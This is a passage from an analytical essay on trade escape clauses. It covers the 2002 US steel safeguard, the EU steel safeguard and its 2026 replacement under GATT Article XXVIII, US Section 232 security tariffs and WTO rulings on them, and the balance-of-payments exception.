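The US International Trade Commission (ITC), which had investigated the imports, had not adequately explained how unforeseen developments led to the imports of each product. For flat-rolled steel, hot-rolled bar and stainless steel rod, it had compared imports at the start and end of the period without explaining why a decline towards the end did not matter. It had also counted imports from all countries when assessing injury, although the tariffs exempted four of them. The United States needed to show that the remaining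 imports alone caused serious injury.

The Appellate Body found the American explanation inadequate and declined to rule on whether imports had caused the injury for seven of the products. The complainants went further in their joint statement, which a Dutch site carries under the title *Staalbeleid VS*, and declared that imports of most of the products had not increased. Unlike the hat ruling of 1951, this kind of review puts the burden of proof on the government using the escape clause. But it tests the quality of a published report, so a government that faced a genuine shock can lose if its report is poorly argued.

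### What caused the withdrawal

Bush ended the tariffs on 5 December 2003. WTO members were due to adopt the ruling on 10 December, and Agence France-Presse (2003) reported that European duties would follow on 15 December. These duties would have covered about $2.2 billion of American exports.

The administration denied that it had given in. Bush's *Statement on the Decision To Terminate Temporary Safeguards* (2003) declared that the tariffs had "achieved their purpose" and that economic circumstances had changed. The US trade representative, Robert Zoellick, denied that the European threat had directly contributed to the decision, though he added, "We avoided any retaliation" (Fox News, *Steel tariff removal opens electoral struggle*). A senior Bush aide was more direct, saying, "Defiance had real costs" (Deseret News, *Bush yields to WTO, lifts tariffs on steel*, 2003).

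American companies that bought steel had also turned against the tariffs. Many could not pass on the higher prices, because their customers threatened to buy from China or elsewhere. Analysts told the Los Angeles Times that these industries had lost as many jobs as the tariffs had saved in steel towns. The ITC's own studies, however, found that the tariffs had helped steelmakers and hurt the wider economy only to a rather limited extent, according to Scoop's *U.S. Disagrees With WTO On Steel Duties* (2003).

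The timing suggests that the threat of retaliation was the immediate cause of Bush's decision to lift the tariffs. Steel users' complaints were well known by September 2003, when the ITC published its studies, yet in October an American trade official reportedly said there was no deadline for a decision. Bush decided within four weeks of the ruling, and less than two weeks before the European duties were due. The ruling mattered largely because it triggered the long list of European duties. But the United States also had its own reasons to respect the ruling, since it won more WTO cases than it lost and ignoring this one would have encouraged other countries to ignore rulings too.

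Domestic opposition to the tariffs probably made it easier for Bush to concede, and the European threat strengthened that opposition. The EU had chosen to target products from politically important states, including Florida citrus and Carolina textiles. According to Deseret News, executives from carmakers and other steel users warned at Bush's fundraising events that European sanctions would be disastrous for their exports. It is hard to know whether steel users would have prevailed without the European threat, or whether the threat would have worked if Bush's supporters had been united behind the tariffs.

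By then the tariffs had been in force for more than 20 months, or 57 percent of their planned three years. Nearly all of that time came before the Appellate Body's ruling. The United States did not have to compensate exporters for that period, because WTO remedies apply only to the future. Much of the political benefit had also come early. Steel-state lawmakers had helped Bush win new powers to negotiate trade agreements, and Republicans had won key congressional races in November 2002.

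This delay undermines deterrence even if the tribunal never makes a mistake. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that escape is only a temptation, and that each year it is worth 4 to the government and costs its partners 6. If the government keeps its tariffs for 20 months and withdraws them when it loses, it gains about 6.7 and pays nothing. Charging it for its partners' losses from the first day would cost it 10 and make the false claim unprofitable. But if it had only an even chance of losing, the expected charge would be 5, and the false claim would be profitable again.

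### Why cheaper safeguards stayed rare

Governments rarely used safeguards even after the WTO agreement removed, for a measure's first three years, the need to compensate exporting countries or face retaliation. This suggests that this need had not been the main obstacle under the GATT. Bown counts only 20 safeguards in the agreement's first five years, whereas governments imposed 333 definitive anti-dumping measures in 1995–97 alone.

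Comparing these numbers exaggerates the gap somewhat, because an anti-dumping measure usually targets one product from one country, while a safeguard covers nearly all suppliers. But governments already preferred anti-dumping measures between 1987 and 1994, when they took more than 700 of them and 18 safeguard measures under Article XIX.

Bown's explanation is that illegal anti-dumping duties exposed governments to no greater losses than lawful safeguards. For example, a government might lose 6 from retaliation if its safeguard does not qualify for the three-year exemption. If it imposes an unjustified anti-dumping duty instead, the exporting country has to win a dispute before it can retaliate, and the WTO limits that retaliation to the same 6. If the exporting country has an even chance of winning, the government's expected loss is 3, and it comes later. The loss may be smaller still if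 the exporting country is too small to retaliate effectively.

This argument works less well when a safeguard requires no compensation, but anti-dumping measures have other attractions. A government can aim them at particular exporters. It can also accept a foreign firm's promise to raise its prices, which lets the firm earn more on each sale, much as a voluntary export restraint did. The Agreement on Safeguards bans these restraints but does not cover measures taken under other trade rules, so governments could still relabel a restraint as an anti-dumping measure. Bown does not compare the injury that a government must prove under each set of rules, although the easier standard for anti-dumping duties may explain some of their popularity.

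Since safeguards could hardly be made more attractive to governments, Bown proposed making anti-dumping duties less so. A government would place the revenue from a disputed anti-dumping duty in an escrow account and return it to the exporters if it lost the dispute. This would also help small countries, which could recover money without having to retaliate. If the same rule had applied to safeguards, the United States could have lost the revenue it collected on steel before the ruling.

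Safeguards have since become more common. The WTO (2026) reported that on 26 October 2026 its Committee on Safeguards reviewed actions that 18 members had notified since April, covering 39 products. Switzerland observed that the 48 agenda items on such actions were a record. These actions can include investigations that never lead to a restriction, so the figures are not directly comparable with Bown's 20 measures.

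The main users of safeguards have also changed. Australia, the EEC, the United States and Canada took 111 of the 150 actions under the GATT. In the 2026 review, Indonesia, Madagascar, Morocco, South Africa and Türkiye accounted for almost 60 percent. Members also questioned the restrictions that the EU and Britain had introduced after their steel safeguards expired.

### Access to escape and deeper commitments

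Anti-dumping duties are popular, but governments would not necessarily have liberalised more without them. In *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?*, Kucik and Reinhardt (2008) tested the claim that countries are willing to promise more when they can escape their commitments. They compared countries that had a domestic anti-dumping system with those that did not. A country that already plans to join the WTO and open its markets has more reason to create such a system, so a simple comparison would mislead. They therefore used a statistical model to try to separate the effect of having the system from the reasons for adopting it.

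After this correction, countries with an anti-dumping system were significantly more likely to join the WTO, accept tighter limits on their tariffs and charge lower tariffs in practice. This fits Rosendorff and Milner's view that governments promise more when they can escape their promises. The study did not compare anti-dumping with a stricter escape clause, so it does not show that governments need one this loosely controlled. Standard tariff data also leave out anti-dumping duties, so countries that use them heavily may be less open than their tariffs suggest.

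Baccini and co-authors later found a similar association between depth and flexibility in preferential trade agreements, which cover smaller groups of countries. But Pelc finds that countries use flexibility provisions more often as soon as they make more ambitious commitments, and that the resulting unpredictability acts as a significant tax on trade. Exporters therefore gain less from a deeper commitment than the lower tariff alone would suggest.

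## The European Union's steel safeguard at its eight-year limit

The American steel tariffs of 2002 ended after 20 months, well short of the WTO's eight-year limit. The EU's steel safeguard began in July 2018 and lasted until 30 June 2026, the last day the limit allowed. Tighter restrictions with no end date replaced it the next day.

### The 2018 trigger

In March 2018 the United States put tariffs on steel from most of the world. The European Commission expected steel shut out of America to come to Europe instead, and opened an investigation within three weeks. It imposed provisional restrictions in July and final ones in February 2019.

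The safeguard set tariff-rate quotas for 26 categories of steel. Importers could bring in steel in each category free of the extra duty up to a tonnage based on past trade. Once they had used up a quota, they paid an extra 25 percent on further imports.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/159* (2019) reports that steel imports rose 71 percent, from 18.3 million tonnes in 2013 to 31.3 million in the year to June 2018, and that their market share rose from 12.7 to 18.8 percent. The Commission attributed this surge to three unforeseen developments. World steelmaking capacity had kept growing after 2011, although economic logic suggested it would shrink; other countries were opening more trade cases against foreign steel, up from 77 a year in 2011–13 to 117 in 2015–16; and the United States had imposed tariffs on steel.

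The American tariffs were an outside shock, but they came after most of the rise in imports, which took place between 2013 and 2016. European steelmakers had recovered from a loss of 0.9 percent of turnover in 2013 to a profit of 5.6 percent in 2017. The Commission therefore relied on a threat of serious injury, which the agreement also accepts, and its case depended on a forecast of how much more steel would arrive. Some parties objected that imports in 2013 had been abnormally low, which made the later rise look larger.

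### Two extensions

The safeguard was due to last three years, with quotas growing by 5 percent a year, according to Cyprus Mail's *WTO backs some Turkish claims against EU steel import curbs* (2022). In 2021, twelve member states asked the Commission to consider extending it, and in 2024 fourteen did so.

The European Commission gave brief reasons for the first extension. Its *EU prolongs steel safeguard for three years* (2021) noted that the American tariffs were still in force, and found that the industry still needed protection and was adjusting to higher imports.

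*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/1782* (2024) gives a longer list of reasons for the second extension. The American tariffs remained, and the world could make over 550 million tonnes more steel a year than it produced. China's exports had risen by 24 million tonnes in 2023, pushing other exporters out of Asian markets and towards Europe. European steelmakers' profits had fallen from 10.3 percent of turnover in 2022 to 0.3 percent in 2023.

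The import figures supported the extension less well. Imports had fallen by 17 percent since 2021, and importers had left 7 to 8.5 million tonnes of quota unused in each of the previous two years. The Commission replied that demand had fallen too, so imports still held 21.5 percent of the market, compared with an average of 16.4 percent before the final safeguard. It also argued that an extension did not require a new rise in imports, only a likelihood that they would rise and cause serious injury if the safeguard lapsed.

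Almost any industry with strong foreign competitors could meet that test, because it needs the safeguard when it is losing money, and any profits it makes may be due to the safeguard. The EU kept its restrictions through 2021 and 2022, when its steelmakers earned 9 to 10 percent, and did not end them early after a review in 2023.

One party argued that the WTO agreement allowed only one extension because it refers to "extension" in the singular. The Commission pointed to the phrase "any extension" and extended the safeguard again, but it accepted that the eight-year limit ruled out keeping the measure beyond 30 June 2026.

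The duty to relax the restrictions gradually had much less effect. Annual quota growth fell from the planned 5 percent to 3 percent in 2021, and later to 1 percent. In March 2025 the Commission cut it to 0.1 percent for the final year, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission further restricts steel imports*. On a total quota of about 35 million tonnes, that is an increase of only 35,000 tonnes. The EU also limited how much any one country could ship under the shared quotas for some products. Japan complained that its exports of these products had "drastically decreased" as a result, according to Kanth's *Trade* (2026), a report for the Third World Network.

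### Türkiye's challenge

Türkiye brought a WTO complaint in March 2020, and a panel ruled in April 2022. *EU's safeguard measure on steel products held WTO-illegal* (Raja, 2022) explains that the panel found the Commission had not established that the unforeseen developments caused the rise in imports. The panel also found that the Commission had not identified the trade obligations that contributed to the rise, and that two central parts of its finding on the threat of injury lacked a factual basis. The panel rejected Türkiye's other main objections, including that the quotas were growing too slowly, and declined its request to suggest that the EU revoke the safeguard.

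The EU responded by improving its explanation, leaving the quotas and the duty unchanged. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/104* (2023) added an annex of further reasoning to the original decision, using only data available when that decision was made, and backdated it to February 2019. Several parties argued that defects in the reasoning could not be repaired afterwards. The Commission answered that the whole purpose of complying with a ruling was to let an authority give better reasons.

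The United States had lost on similar grounds in 2003, and it withdrew its tariffs because that ruling was about to trigger European duties. By the time Türkiye won, however, the three-year exemption from retaliation had run out, so its victory gave exporters no new right to retaliate under the safeguards agreement. If a government can answer an adverse ruling with a better report, losing requires little more of it than writing that report.

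### Did anyone collect compensation?

Exporting countries began asking for compensation before the three retaliation-free years were over. India, Russia, Türkiye and Switzerland raised the matter after the EU proposed changes to the quotas in 2020, according to S&P Global (2021). India went furthest. It proposed extra duties worth €292 million on European goods in 2021, India Seatrade News reported, and notified the WTO in September 2024 that it had decided to suspend concessions.

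Businessworld's *India to impose retaliatory measures on EU steel tariffs* reports that India put its lost trade between 2018 and 2023 at $4.412 billion and the corresponding duties at $1.103 billion. The second figure is exactly 25 percent of the first, so India appears to have applied the safeguard duty rate to an estimate of lost sales rather than used a record of what European customs collected. The calculation also includes the safeguard's first three years, which the exemption may cover.

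Talks between India and the EU failed, and in a later notice India still only reserved its right to retaliate, according to Deccan Herald's *India proposes retaliatory duties after EU extends safeguard measures*. It is unclear whether India ever charged the duties. The retaliation that was supposed to start in the fourth year seems to have been mostly threatened rather than carried out.

### The measure that replaced it

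The new restrictions come from *Addressing the negative trade-related effects of global overcapacity* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), a regulation that took effect on 1 July 2026. According to the Council, it cuts the quotas by 47 percent from their 2024 level, which implies a 2024 total of about 34.6 million tonnes.

| | Safeguard | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Annual duty-free quota | About 34.6 million tonnes (2024) | 18.3 million tonnes |
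| Duty above the quota | 25 percent | 50 percent |
| Change in the quota | Growth each year, slowing to 0.1 percent | No scheduled growth; the Commission may set the total between 14.4 and 22.2 million tonnes |
| End date | 30 June 2026 | None |
| WTO basis | Article XIX and the Agreement on Safeguards | Article XXVIII |

The old quotas together exceeded the EU's imports, although some individual quotas ran out quickly. The new total is about a third below the 28 million tonnes that the EU imported in 2023. The EU calculated the new total by applying the import share of 2013, around 13 percent, to its steel consumption in 2024. Its permanent rules are therefore based on a year that critics of the safeguard had called abnormally low for imports.

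The official explanation also changed. In 2019 the Commission had to describe excess steel capacity as an unforeseen development. The 2026 regulation calls it "a structural problem unlikely to be resolved in the short or medium-term". That may well be true, but a clause meant for temporary emergencies is poorly suited to such a problem. The regulation requires regular reviews, including an evaluation of its effectiveness by June 2029, but it stays in force unless the EU changes or repeals it.

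Britain kept the EU's steel safeguard after leaving the bloc, and other WTO members complained that it had not carried out a proper investigation of its own. In March 2026 it made the same request as the EU under Article XXVIII, and it changed its steel commitments after its safeguard expired.

### What Article XXVIII requires

Article XXVIII of the GATT lets a member permanently raise a tariff ceiling without showing injury, a surge in imports or an unforeseen event. The member must negotiate with its main suppliers and any others that hold negotiating rights, and it normally offers them lower tariffs on other goods to keep the overall balance of concessions the same. If they cannot agree, it may raise the ceiling anyway, and those suppliers may withdraw substantially equivalent concessions. Unlike a safeguard, the change comes with no three-year exemption from retaliation.

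Under a 1994 WTO understanding, a member that replaces an unlimited concession with a quota owes compensation for the gap between the quota and expected future trade. Expected trade is at least the latest year's imports plus 10 percent. If a country imported 100 tonnes last year and now sets a quota of 60, its expected trade is at least 110 tonnes, so it owes compensation for at least 50. With European imports at their 2023 level, the gap would be at least 12.5 million tonnes a year.

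On paper, then, renegotiating under Article XXVIII is more burdensome than a safeguard. The EU asked to raise its tariff ceilings on steel from zero to 50 percent, and the EU and British requests cover nearly 400 tariff lines, according to Kanth. One negotiator told Kanth that members generally see Article XXVIII as a tool for limited adjustments. Another said the safeguards' expiry had triggered both requests, since such measures cannot continue indefinitely.

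The EU raised its duty before agreeing on compensation with its suppliers. Suppliers originally had until January 2027 to withdraw concessions in response. In November 2026, members extended this deadline to 1 July 2027 at the EU's request, according to the WTO's *Goods Council agrees to modernize notification reporting, reviews trade concerns* (2026). Most of the members that spoke welcomed the extra time. GATT members often extended their ninety-day limit in the same way. The extension means the new duty could be in force for a full year before the EU gives anything in return.

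The EU may also be able to compensate some suppliers at the expense of others. Under the regulation, the Commission can take Article XXVIII agreements into account when it divides the quotas among countries. For example, a larger share for Korea would leave less for Japan or Türkiye unless the Commission also raised the total. Exporters with a guaranteed share might also benefit from higher European prices, as exporters did under voluntary export restraints. The first division of the quotas lasts six months at most, according to the European Commission's *New rules to protect EU steel industry*, so suppliers are negotiating over compensation before they know their next shares.

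### Did the time limit work?

Japan raised the question of relabelling when the Committee on Safeguards met on 26 October 2026. According to the WTO's account of the meeting, Japan was concerned that the EU appeared to want restrictions equivalent to the expired safeguard. Japan and Indonesia questioned whether this was consistent with the Agreement on Safeguards, and China and Australia objected to how restrictive the measure was. The EU replied that the measure was not a safeguard. Britain said the same of its own measure when Japan and Korea questioned it.

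The EU's legal position is probably sound, because the agreement does not cover measures a member takes under other GATT provisions. The label "safeguard" also matters a great deal, because after an eight-year safeguard the EU would have to wait until mid-2034 before using another on the same products. Yet the regulation describes the need for "a measure replacing" the safeguard, and a Commission web page on the subject is titled *New EU safeguards on steel imports from third countries*.

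There is a good case that the limit worked. The reasoning behind the 2024 extension would have supported another in 2026, but the limit ruled it out. To keep restricting steel, the EU had to pass a new law, open negotiations with its suppliers and accept that they could retaliate without first winning a dispute. It also had to stop treating a lasting problem as an emergency. Governments have ended emergency tariffs this way since the 1950s, including the American tariff on fur felt hats.

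For steel exporters, however, protection continued without a break. It became much stricter and lost the growing quotas and end date that had made the safeguard temporary. A government that expects to move to Article XXVIII after eight years has little reason to make its industry adjust in the meantime.

Which view is right depends mainly on whether the EU compensates its suppliers. Article XXVIII requires no proof, so only the compensation owed can deter a government from using it opportunistically. If suppliers obtain concessions that match their losses, the time limit will have led the EU to replace protection that required little compensation with protection that requires full compensation. If they settle for shares of a smaller quota, or let the July 2027 deadline pass as India appears to have let its own threats lapse, the EU will have made a temporary measure permanent while giving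 up almost nothing in return.

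## US metal tariffs justified by national security

The EU had to negotiate with its suppliers when it moved its steel restrictions from the safeguard rules to Article XXVIII. The United States, by contrast, had already justified the steel and aluminium tariffs it announced in March 2018 under Article XXI of the GATT, the security exception, which it interprets as requiring neither compensation nor proof. WTO panels later rejected the security defence, but they held that exporting countries had no right to rebalance. The tariffs have now lasted longer than the eight years that the rules allow for a safeguard.

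### Article XXI and the Russian transit case

Article XXI lets a member take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", provided that the action:

- relates to nuclear materials;
- relates to the arms trade, or to other goods that supply a military establishment; or
- takes place "in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

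The article requires no compensation and sets no time limit. Governments long disagreed about what the words "which it considers" apply to. If the words apply to the three conditions as well as the need for action, the exception is self-judging, and a government can use it whenever it declares that a condition holds.

American officials argued over this point when they drafted the text in 1947, according to the WTO (2019) panel report on Russian transit restrictions. Some wanted the United States to keep complete freedom of action. Others feared that foreign governments would abuse the same freedom and ruin the trade charter under negotiation, and one of them would rather have abandoned the charter.

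The 2019 report was the first WTO ruling on the exception. From January 2016, Russia closed its border with Ukraine to goods travelling from Ukraine to Kazakhstan by road or rail. The goods had to enter Russia from Belarus, with special seals and registration cards, and from July some could not cross Russia at all. Russia argued that the panel had no jurisdiction once Russia had invoked Article XXI, and it did not answer Ukraine's evidence in detail. The United States, a third party in the case, called the dispute "non-justiciable", arguing that no legal criteria existed for judging what a government considers essential to its security.

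The panel disagreed with both. It reasoned that the three conditions exist to limit a government's discretion, which they could not do if that government decided whether they were met. A member's obligations would then depend on its own will. It therefore concluded that the existence of an emergency is an objective fact that a panel can check. It defined an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state, and excluded ordinary political and economic disputes.

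Once a panel accepts that there is an emergency, it reviews the government's measures much less strictly. The government decides which of its security interests are essential and what it needs to do to protect them, as long as it acts in good faith and its measures are a plausible response to the emergency. Russia met these conditions, and the case note *Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* remarks that it is unusual for a WTO panel to find no breach.

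The panel also declined to assign responsibility for the conflict, although it cited a UN resolution that condemned Russia's occupation of Crimea. Unlike the safeguard rules, Article XXI does not require an unforeseen development, so a state can invoke it over an emergency it helped create.

### The tariffs of 2018

Section 232 of the US Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. According to the WTO panel report *China – Additional Duties on Certain Products from the United States* (2023), the Commerce Department concluded that imports were displacing American steel and aluminium production, which the country might need in a long war or a national emergency. President Trump then imposed tariffs of 25 percent on steel and 10 percent on aluminium.

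In a memorandum, the secretary of defense agreed that unfairly traded imports harmed national security. But he also put military demand at about 3 percent of US production of each metal and found that imports did not stop defense programs from getting what they needed. The Commerce Department's case therefore depended on critical infrastructure and on the idea that commercial mills could switch to military work in a crisis. The argument is coherent, but it could justify protecting almost any industry whose factories might be useful in a war.

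The United States exempted Argentina and Australia from both the steel and aluminum tariffs, and Brazil and South Korea from the steel tariff, citing its security ties with them. Several of these countries had to accept quotas instead, and China compared the arrangements to the voluntary export restraints that the WTO had banned.

China mainly argued that the tariffs were safeguards in substance. The Commerce Department had examined rising imports, lost jobs and the finances of domestic producers, much as an authority does when it assesses serious injury in a safeguard investigation. The classification mattered because a country harmed by a safeguard may be able to rebalance within months, without first winning a dispute as it must for most other measures.

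China notified the WTO on 29 March 2018 that it would suspend concessions. It claimed, as the EU had in 2002, that some of the imports had not risen in absolute terms, so the three-year exemption from retaliation did not cover them. On 2 April it added duties of 15 or 25 percent to 128 American products, including fruit and pork. Even if the safeguard rules applied, China should have waited thirty days after its notice, but it acted after four.

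The EU, India, Russia and Türkiye also treated the tariffs as safeguards. In May 2018 India filed a complaint that relied on both the safeguards agreement and the ordinary tariff rules, according to USTR's *Certain Measures on Steel and Aluminum Products*. The United States told its partners that it had never invoked Article XIX and that American law has a separate statute for safeguards, Section 201. It then brought complaints against China, the EU, Türkiye and others that had retaliated.

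### Two lines of rulings

On 9 December 2022, WTO panels ruled on complaints by China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye. In China's case, the panel found that the tariffs exceeded US commitments and that the exemptions discriminated between countries (WTO, 2022).

The United States maintained that Article XXI was self-judging. According to *The Curious Case of US Self-Judging, Part 2* (2023), it also argued near the end of the proceedings that it had acted during an emergency in international relations, and the complainants objected that the argument came late. The claimed emergency was the world's excess capacity to make steel and aluminium. The United States cited statements by the G7 and at the OECD, but these called for cooperation on an economic problem, and the panel did not accept that the situation was grave enough. *Some Questions after the WTO Panel Reports on the U.S. Section 232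 Tariffs* (2022) asks whether the result would have been different if the United States had named a military danger, such as a conflict with China, and argued that it needed steel to prepare for it. The Russian case suggests that such a claim would have had a better chance, at least if tensions were already high.

The same panel rejected China's claim that the tariffs were safeguards. The question came up again in the American complaint against China's retaliation, which a different panel decided in August 2023. Article 11.1(c) of the Agreement on Safeguards excludes measures that a member takes "pursuant to" other GATT provisions. China argued that "pursuant to" meant consistent with those provisions. If so, a tariff that failed the security test could still count as a safeguard.

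The panel read "pursuant to" as meaning only "under". The neighbouring paragraphs say "conform" where they require conformity, and the French text uses *en vertu de*, "by virtue of". Drafts from 1990 referred to measures "consistent with" or "in conformity with" other provisions, but the negotiators removed those words. The panel therefore only had to decide which provision the United States had acted under. After examining the American statute, the presidential proclamations, the exemptions and what the United States had told WTO committees, it concluded that the United States had acted under Article XXI. China thus had no right to rebalance, and its duties broke its commitments. In December 2023, another WTO panel ruled the same way on Türkiye's duties in *Turkey – Additional Duties on Certain Products from the United States*.

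| Question | What the panels examined | Answer | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Were the tariffs safeguards? | Which provision the United States acted under | No | Exporters may not rebalance |
| Did Article XXI justify them? | Whether there was an emergency in international relations | No | The United States should bring them into line with its commitments |

The two answers are legally compatible. But the first depends heavily on the reasons that the escaping government gives, as *The thin line between "consistent with" GATT Article XXI and "pursuant to"* points out. The panel agreed with China that a government's own label is not decisive, but it relied on documents that the American government had written. A government that wants to avoid the safeguard rules can write such documents with that in mind, and it can avoid those rules even if its security defence later fails.

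China also objected that the ruling made the right to rebalance useless. An exporting country has ninety days to act, far less time than a panel needs to decide whether a measure is a safeguard. The panel answered that governments do not always dispute whether a measure is a safeguard, but a government that has given its safeguard another name always will.

### How the blocked Appellate Body removed the price

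Normally, a country that successfully challenges an unlawful security measure at the World Trade Organization (WTO) can eventually ask for permission to retaliate. An appeal stops this process until the Appellate Body rules. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear new appeals since December 2019 because the United States has blocked members from appointing new judges.

The United States appealed in January 2023, repeating that national security was not open to review (United States, 2023). Its ambassador told WTO members that it "will not cede decision-making over its essential security to WTO panels" (Terra Daily, *US appeals WTO verdicts on steel tariffs*). It had already announced that it would not remove the tariffs in response to the rulings (FX Empire, *WTO finds U.S. metals import tariffs imposed by Trump were not justified*). The appeal put the disputes on hold indefinitely (Wiley,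 *United States Notifies Intent to Appeal WTO Panel Reports on Section 232*).

President Bush lifted his steel tariffs in 2003, within weeks of an Appellate Body ruling that was about to trigger European duties. The 2022 ruling came more than four and a half years after the national security tariffs were imposed and had no such effect. If those tariffs had been imposed as a safeguard, they would already have reached their first four-year limit, and the United States would have had to show that the industry still needed protection to keep them.

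The United States has continued to block appointments to the Appellate Body. On 24 February 2026 it rejected, for the 95th time, a proposal from 130 countries to fill the vacancies (Kanth 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*). At the same meeting it appealed to the Appellate Body against a ruling on American tax credits. It refused the proposal again in April, arguing that the dispute system had gone beyond the rules that members had agreed to, according to *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting*.

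The blockage of WTO appeals also protects countries that retaliate. China and Türkiye appealed against the rulings on their retaliatory duties, so those rulings are not binding either. Some exporters have therefore been able to win concessions from the United States outside the WTO's rules. The EU, for instance, suspended its retaliation after the United States agreed in 2021 to admit a fixed quantity of European metal without the tariffs. Norway and Switzerland, which had not retaliated, gained only reports that the United States could ignore. The compensation each exporter obtained thus depended on how much damage it could do and was willing to risk, and no WTO body checked whether the response was equivalent to the harm.

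### The notices of 2025 and what followed

In 2025 the United States ended the exemptions and raised the aluminium tariff to 25 percent. In June it doubled the rate on steel and aluminium to 50 percent for most countries. It also used Section 232 to put tariffs on cars, car parts and copper.

India asked for consultations under the safeguards agreement in April 2025. The United States replied that the metal tariffs were security measures, according to Outlook Business' *Duty Imposed on Steel, Aluminium on Security Grounds, Not Safeguard Measures*, and the consultations never took place. In May India notified the WTO that it might suspend concessions after thirty days. Its notice described the tariffs as "in essence, safeguard measures", the Third World Network reported. According to India Seatrade News, India estimated that the tariffs affected $7.6 billion of its exports and would yield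 $1.91 billion in duties, and it proposed to collect the same amount from American goods.

The second figure is 25 percent of the first, so India seems to have multiplied its past exports by the tariff rate, as it did in its claim against the EU's steel safeguard. If the tariff reduced trade, this method overstates what American customs would collect. At the 50 percent rate that applied from June, the same method would give about $3.8 billion.

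The United States told the WTO that India had "no legal basis" for retaliation, according to Outlook Business' *India Has No Legal Basis to Hit Back at Steel, Aluminium & Automobiles Tariffs*. Scroll.in reported that India gave a similar notice about car tariffs. India gave another about copper, which the United States rejected in November 2025. India's legal position was weak because every panel to rule on the point had held that the 2018 metal tariffs were not safeguards. But members had not adopted those rulings, so India could keep arguing that the tariffs were safeguards.

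Neither side changed its position in 2026. When the Committee on Safeguards met on 27 April, the United States repeated that its partners had no basis for requesting consultations or suspending concessions. Freight News' *WTO members review safeguard actions, exchange views on measures affecting steel products* reports that India disagreed, while Brazil and China worried about the effect on the trading system. India and Brazil said they would continue to monitor the tariffs, which suggests that India had still not retaliated nearly a year after its first notice.

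American courts and politics influenced the tariffs more than the WTO did. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the broad tariffs President Trump had imposed under an emergency powers law, and the administration immediately introduced a 10 percent global tariff under a different statute. The Section 232 tariffs stayed in place, according to BDO's *Trade policy report Q1 2026* (2026). Japan's trade promotion agency, JETRO (2026), reported that the president temporarily reduced the metal tariffs for certain business sectors in June.

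### Lester and Zhu's proposal

In 2019, Simon Lester and Huan Zhu, then trade analysts at the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, published *A Proposal for "Rebalancing" to Deal with "National Security" Trade Restrictions*, which suggested a procedure modelled on the one for safeguards. A government that restricted trade for security reasons would negotiate compensation with the countries it harmed. If they could not agree, those countries could suspend equivalent concessions without waiting for a panel to decide whether the security claim was true.

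This would end the advantage of relabelling a safeguard as a security measure, because a government using either would have to offer compensation or face retaliation. For the first three years, the security measure would be the less favourable option unless it had an exemption from retaliation similar to the one for safeguards. The proposal also avoids the question on which the United States and the panels disagree most, because no outsider would judge what a government needs for its security. A government that faced a real danger could still act, since the protection would be worth more to it than the lost trade.

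The United States would probably still object. It regards security action as an inherent right, and having to compensate others for using a right is hard to distinguish from a penalty. It has also argued that members harmed by a security measure already have a remedy, the non-violation complaint. In this complaint, a member claims that another's measure has deprived it of expected trade benefits without breaking any rule. A government that loses may keep the measure but should reach a settlement, which can include compensation.

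In principle, a non-violation complaint is close to what Lester and Zhu want, since the government can keep protecting its security but may have to compensate the harmed country. But the harmed country must wait for a panel ruling, and the losing government can appeal that ruling to the Appellate Body, which cannot hear it. Under Lester and Zhu's procedure, the harmed country could act before a ruling, giving the government that wanted to keep its measure a reason to negotiate.

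A more serious difficulty is that some countries harmed by security measures do not deserve compensation. If a state attacks its neighbour and other governments cut off trade with it, rebalancing would entitle the attacker to respond in kind. Such a state may do so anyway, as Russia did in August 2014 when it banned food imports from the United States, the EU and others after they imposed sanctions on it. But an agreement that authorised this response would treat the attacker's losses like those of a Norwegian steelmaker. An exception for real emergencies would solve the problem only if somebody could decide which emergencies were real, and the United States does not accept that a panel may do so.

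Rebalancing would also do little for small exporters, whose tariffs hardly affect a large economy. WTO members normally change their rules by consensus, so the United States could block the proposal. When it appealed in 2023, the United States said it would instead seek an authoritative interpretation of Article XXI.

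## Balance-of-payments restrictions and review with the IMF

The GATT's balance-of-payments exception lets a government restrict imports when it is running short of foreign currency. The government must justify the restrictions to a standing committee, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) tells that committee how large the government's reserves are. By contrast, the United States denies that any outsider may judge its security claims under Article XXI. In February 2026 the United States relied on the balance-of-payments exception for the 10 percent global tariff that replaced the tariffs the Supreme Court had struck down. The new tariff expired before the committee reached a conclusion.

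### The reserves test

A country's monetary reserves are the foreign currency, gold and similar assets it can use to pay for imports, repay foreign debts or support its own currency. Article XII of the GATT lets a government restrict imports only as far as necessary to stop a serious decline in its reserves, to forestall an imminent threat of one, or to rebuild reserves that are very low.

The test suited the fixed exchange rates of 1947. To maintain a fixed rate, a central bank had to sell reserves whenever importers needed more foreign currency than exporters earned. A country whose reserves ran out had to devalue or stop paying. Governments invoked Article XII dozens of times under the GATT, according to the Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank.

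Unlike a safeguard, a balance-of-payments restriction never requires compensation, so only the need to justify it can deter a false claim. The WTO's *Understanding on the Balance-of-Payments Provisions*, part of the 1994 agreements, sets out the procedure:

- The government must notify the WTO within 30 days of announcing a significant restriction.
- It must consult the Committee on Balance-of-Payments Restrictions, which any member may join, within four months of adopting the restriction.
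- It must give the committee a "Basic Document" that describes its finances, its other policies to correct the problem and its plan for removing the restriction.
- The committee reports to the General Council, which runs the WTO between ministerial meetings and can make recommendations. If nobody proposes specific recommendations, the report only records members' different views.

Governments must aim the restriction at the general level of imports, not at particular industries, and should prefer surcharges to quotas. The Understanding sets no maximum duration for the restriction and no waiting period before a government may use the exception again.

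The IMF's role comes from Article XV of the GATT, which requires members to accept its findings of fact about reserves and the balance of payments, and its judgement of what counts as a serious decline in reserves. No other WTO escape clause gives an outside body this much authority over the facts.

### The US surcharge of 1971

The United States imposed a 10 percent import surcharge for balance-of-payments reasons on 16 August 1971, the day after it stopped converting dollars into gold. According to the GATT's *Report of the Working Party on United States Temporary Import Surcharge* (1971), a working party of members met three weeks later and already had the IMF's assessment.

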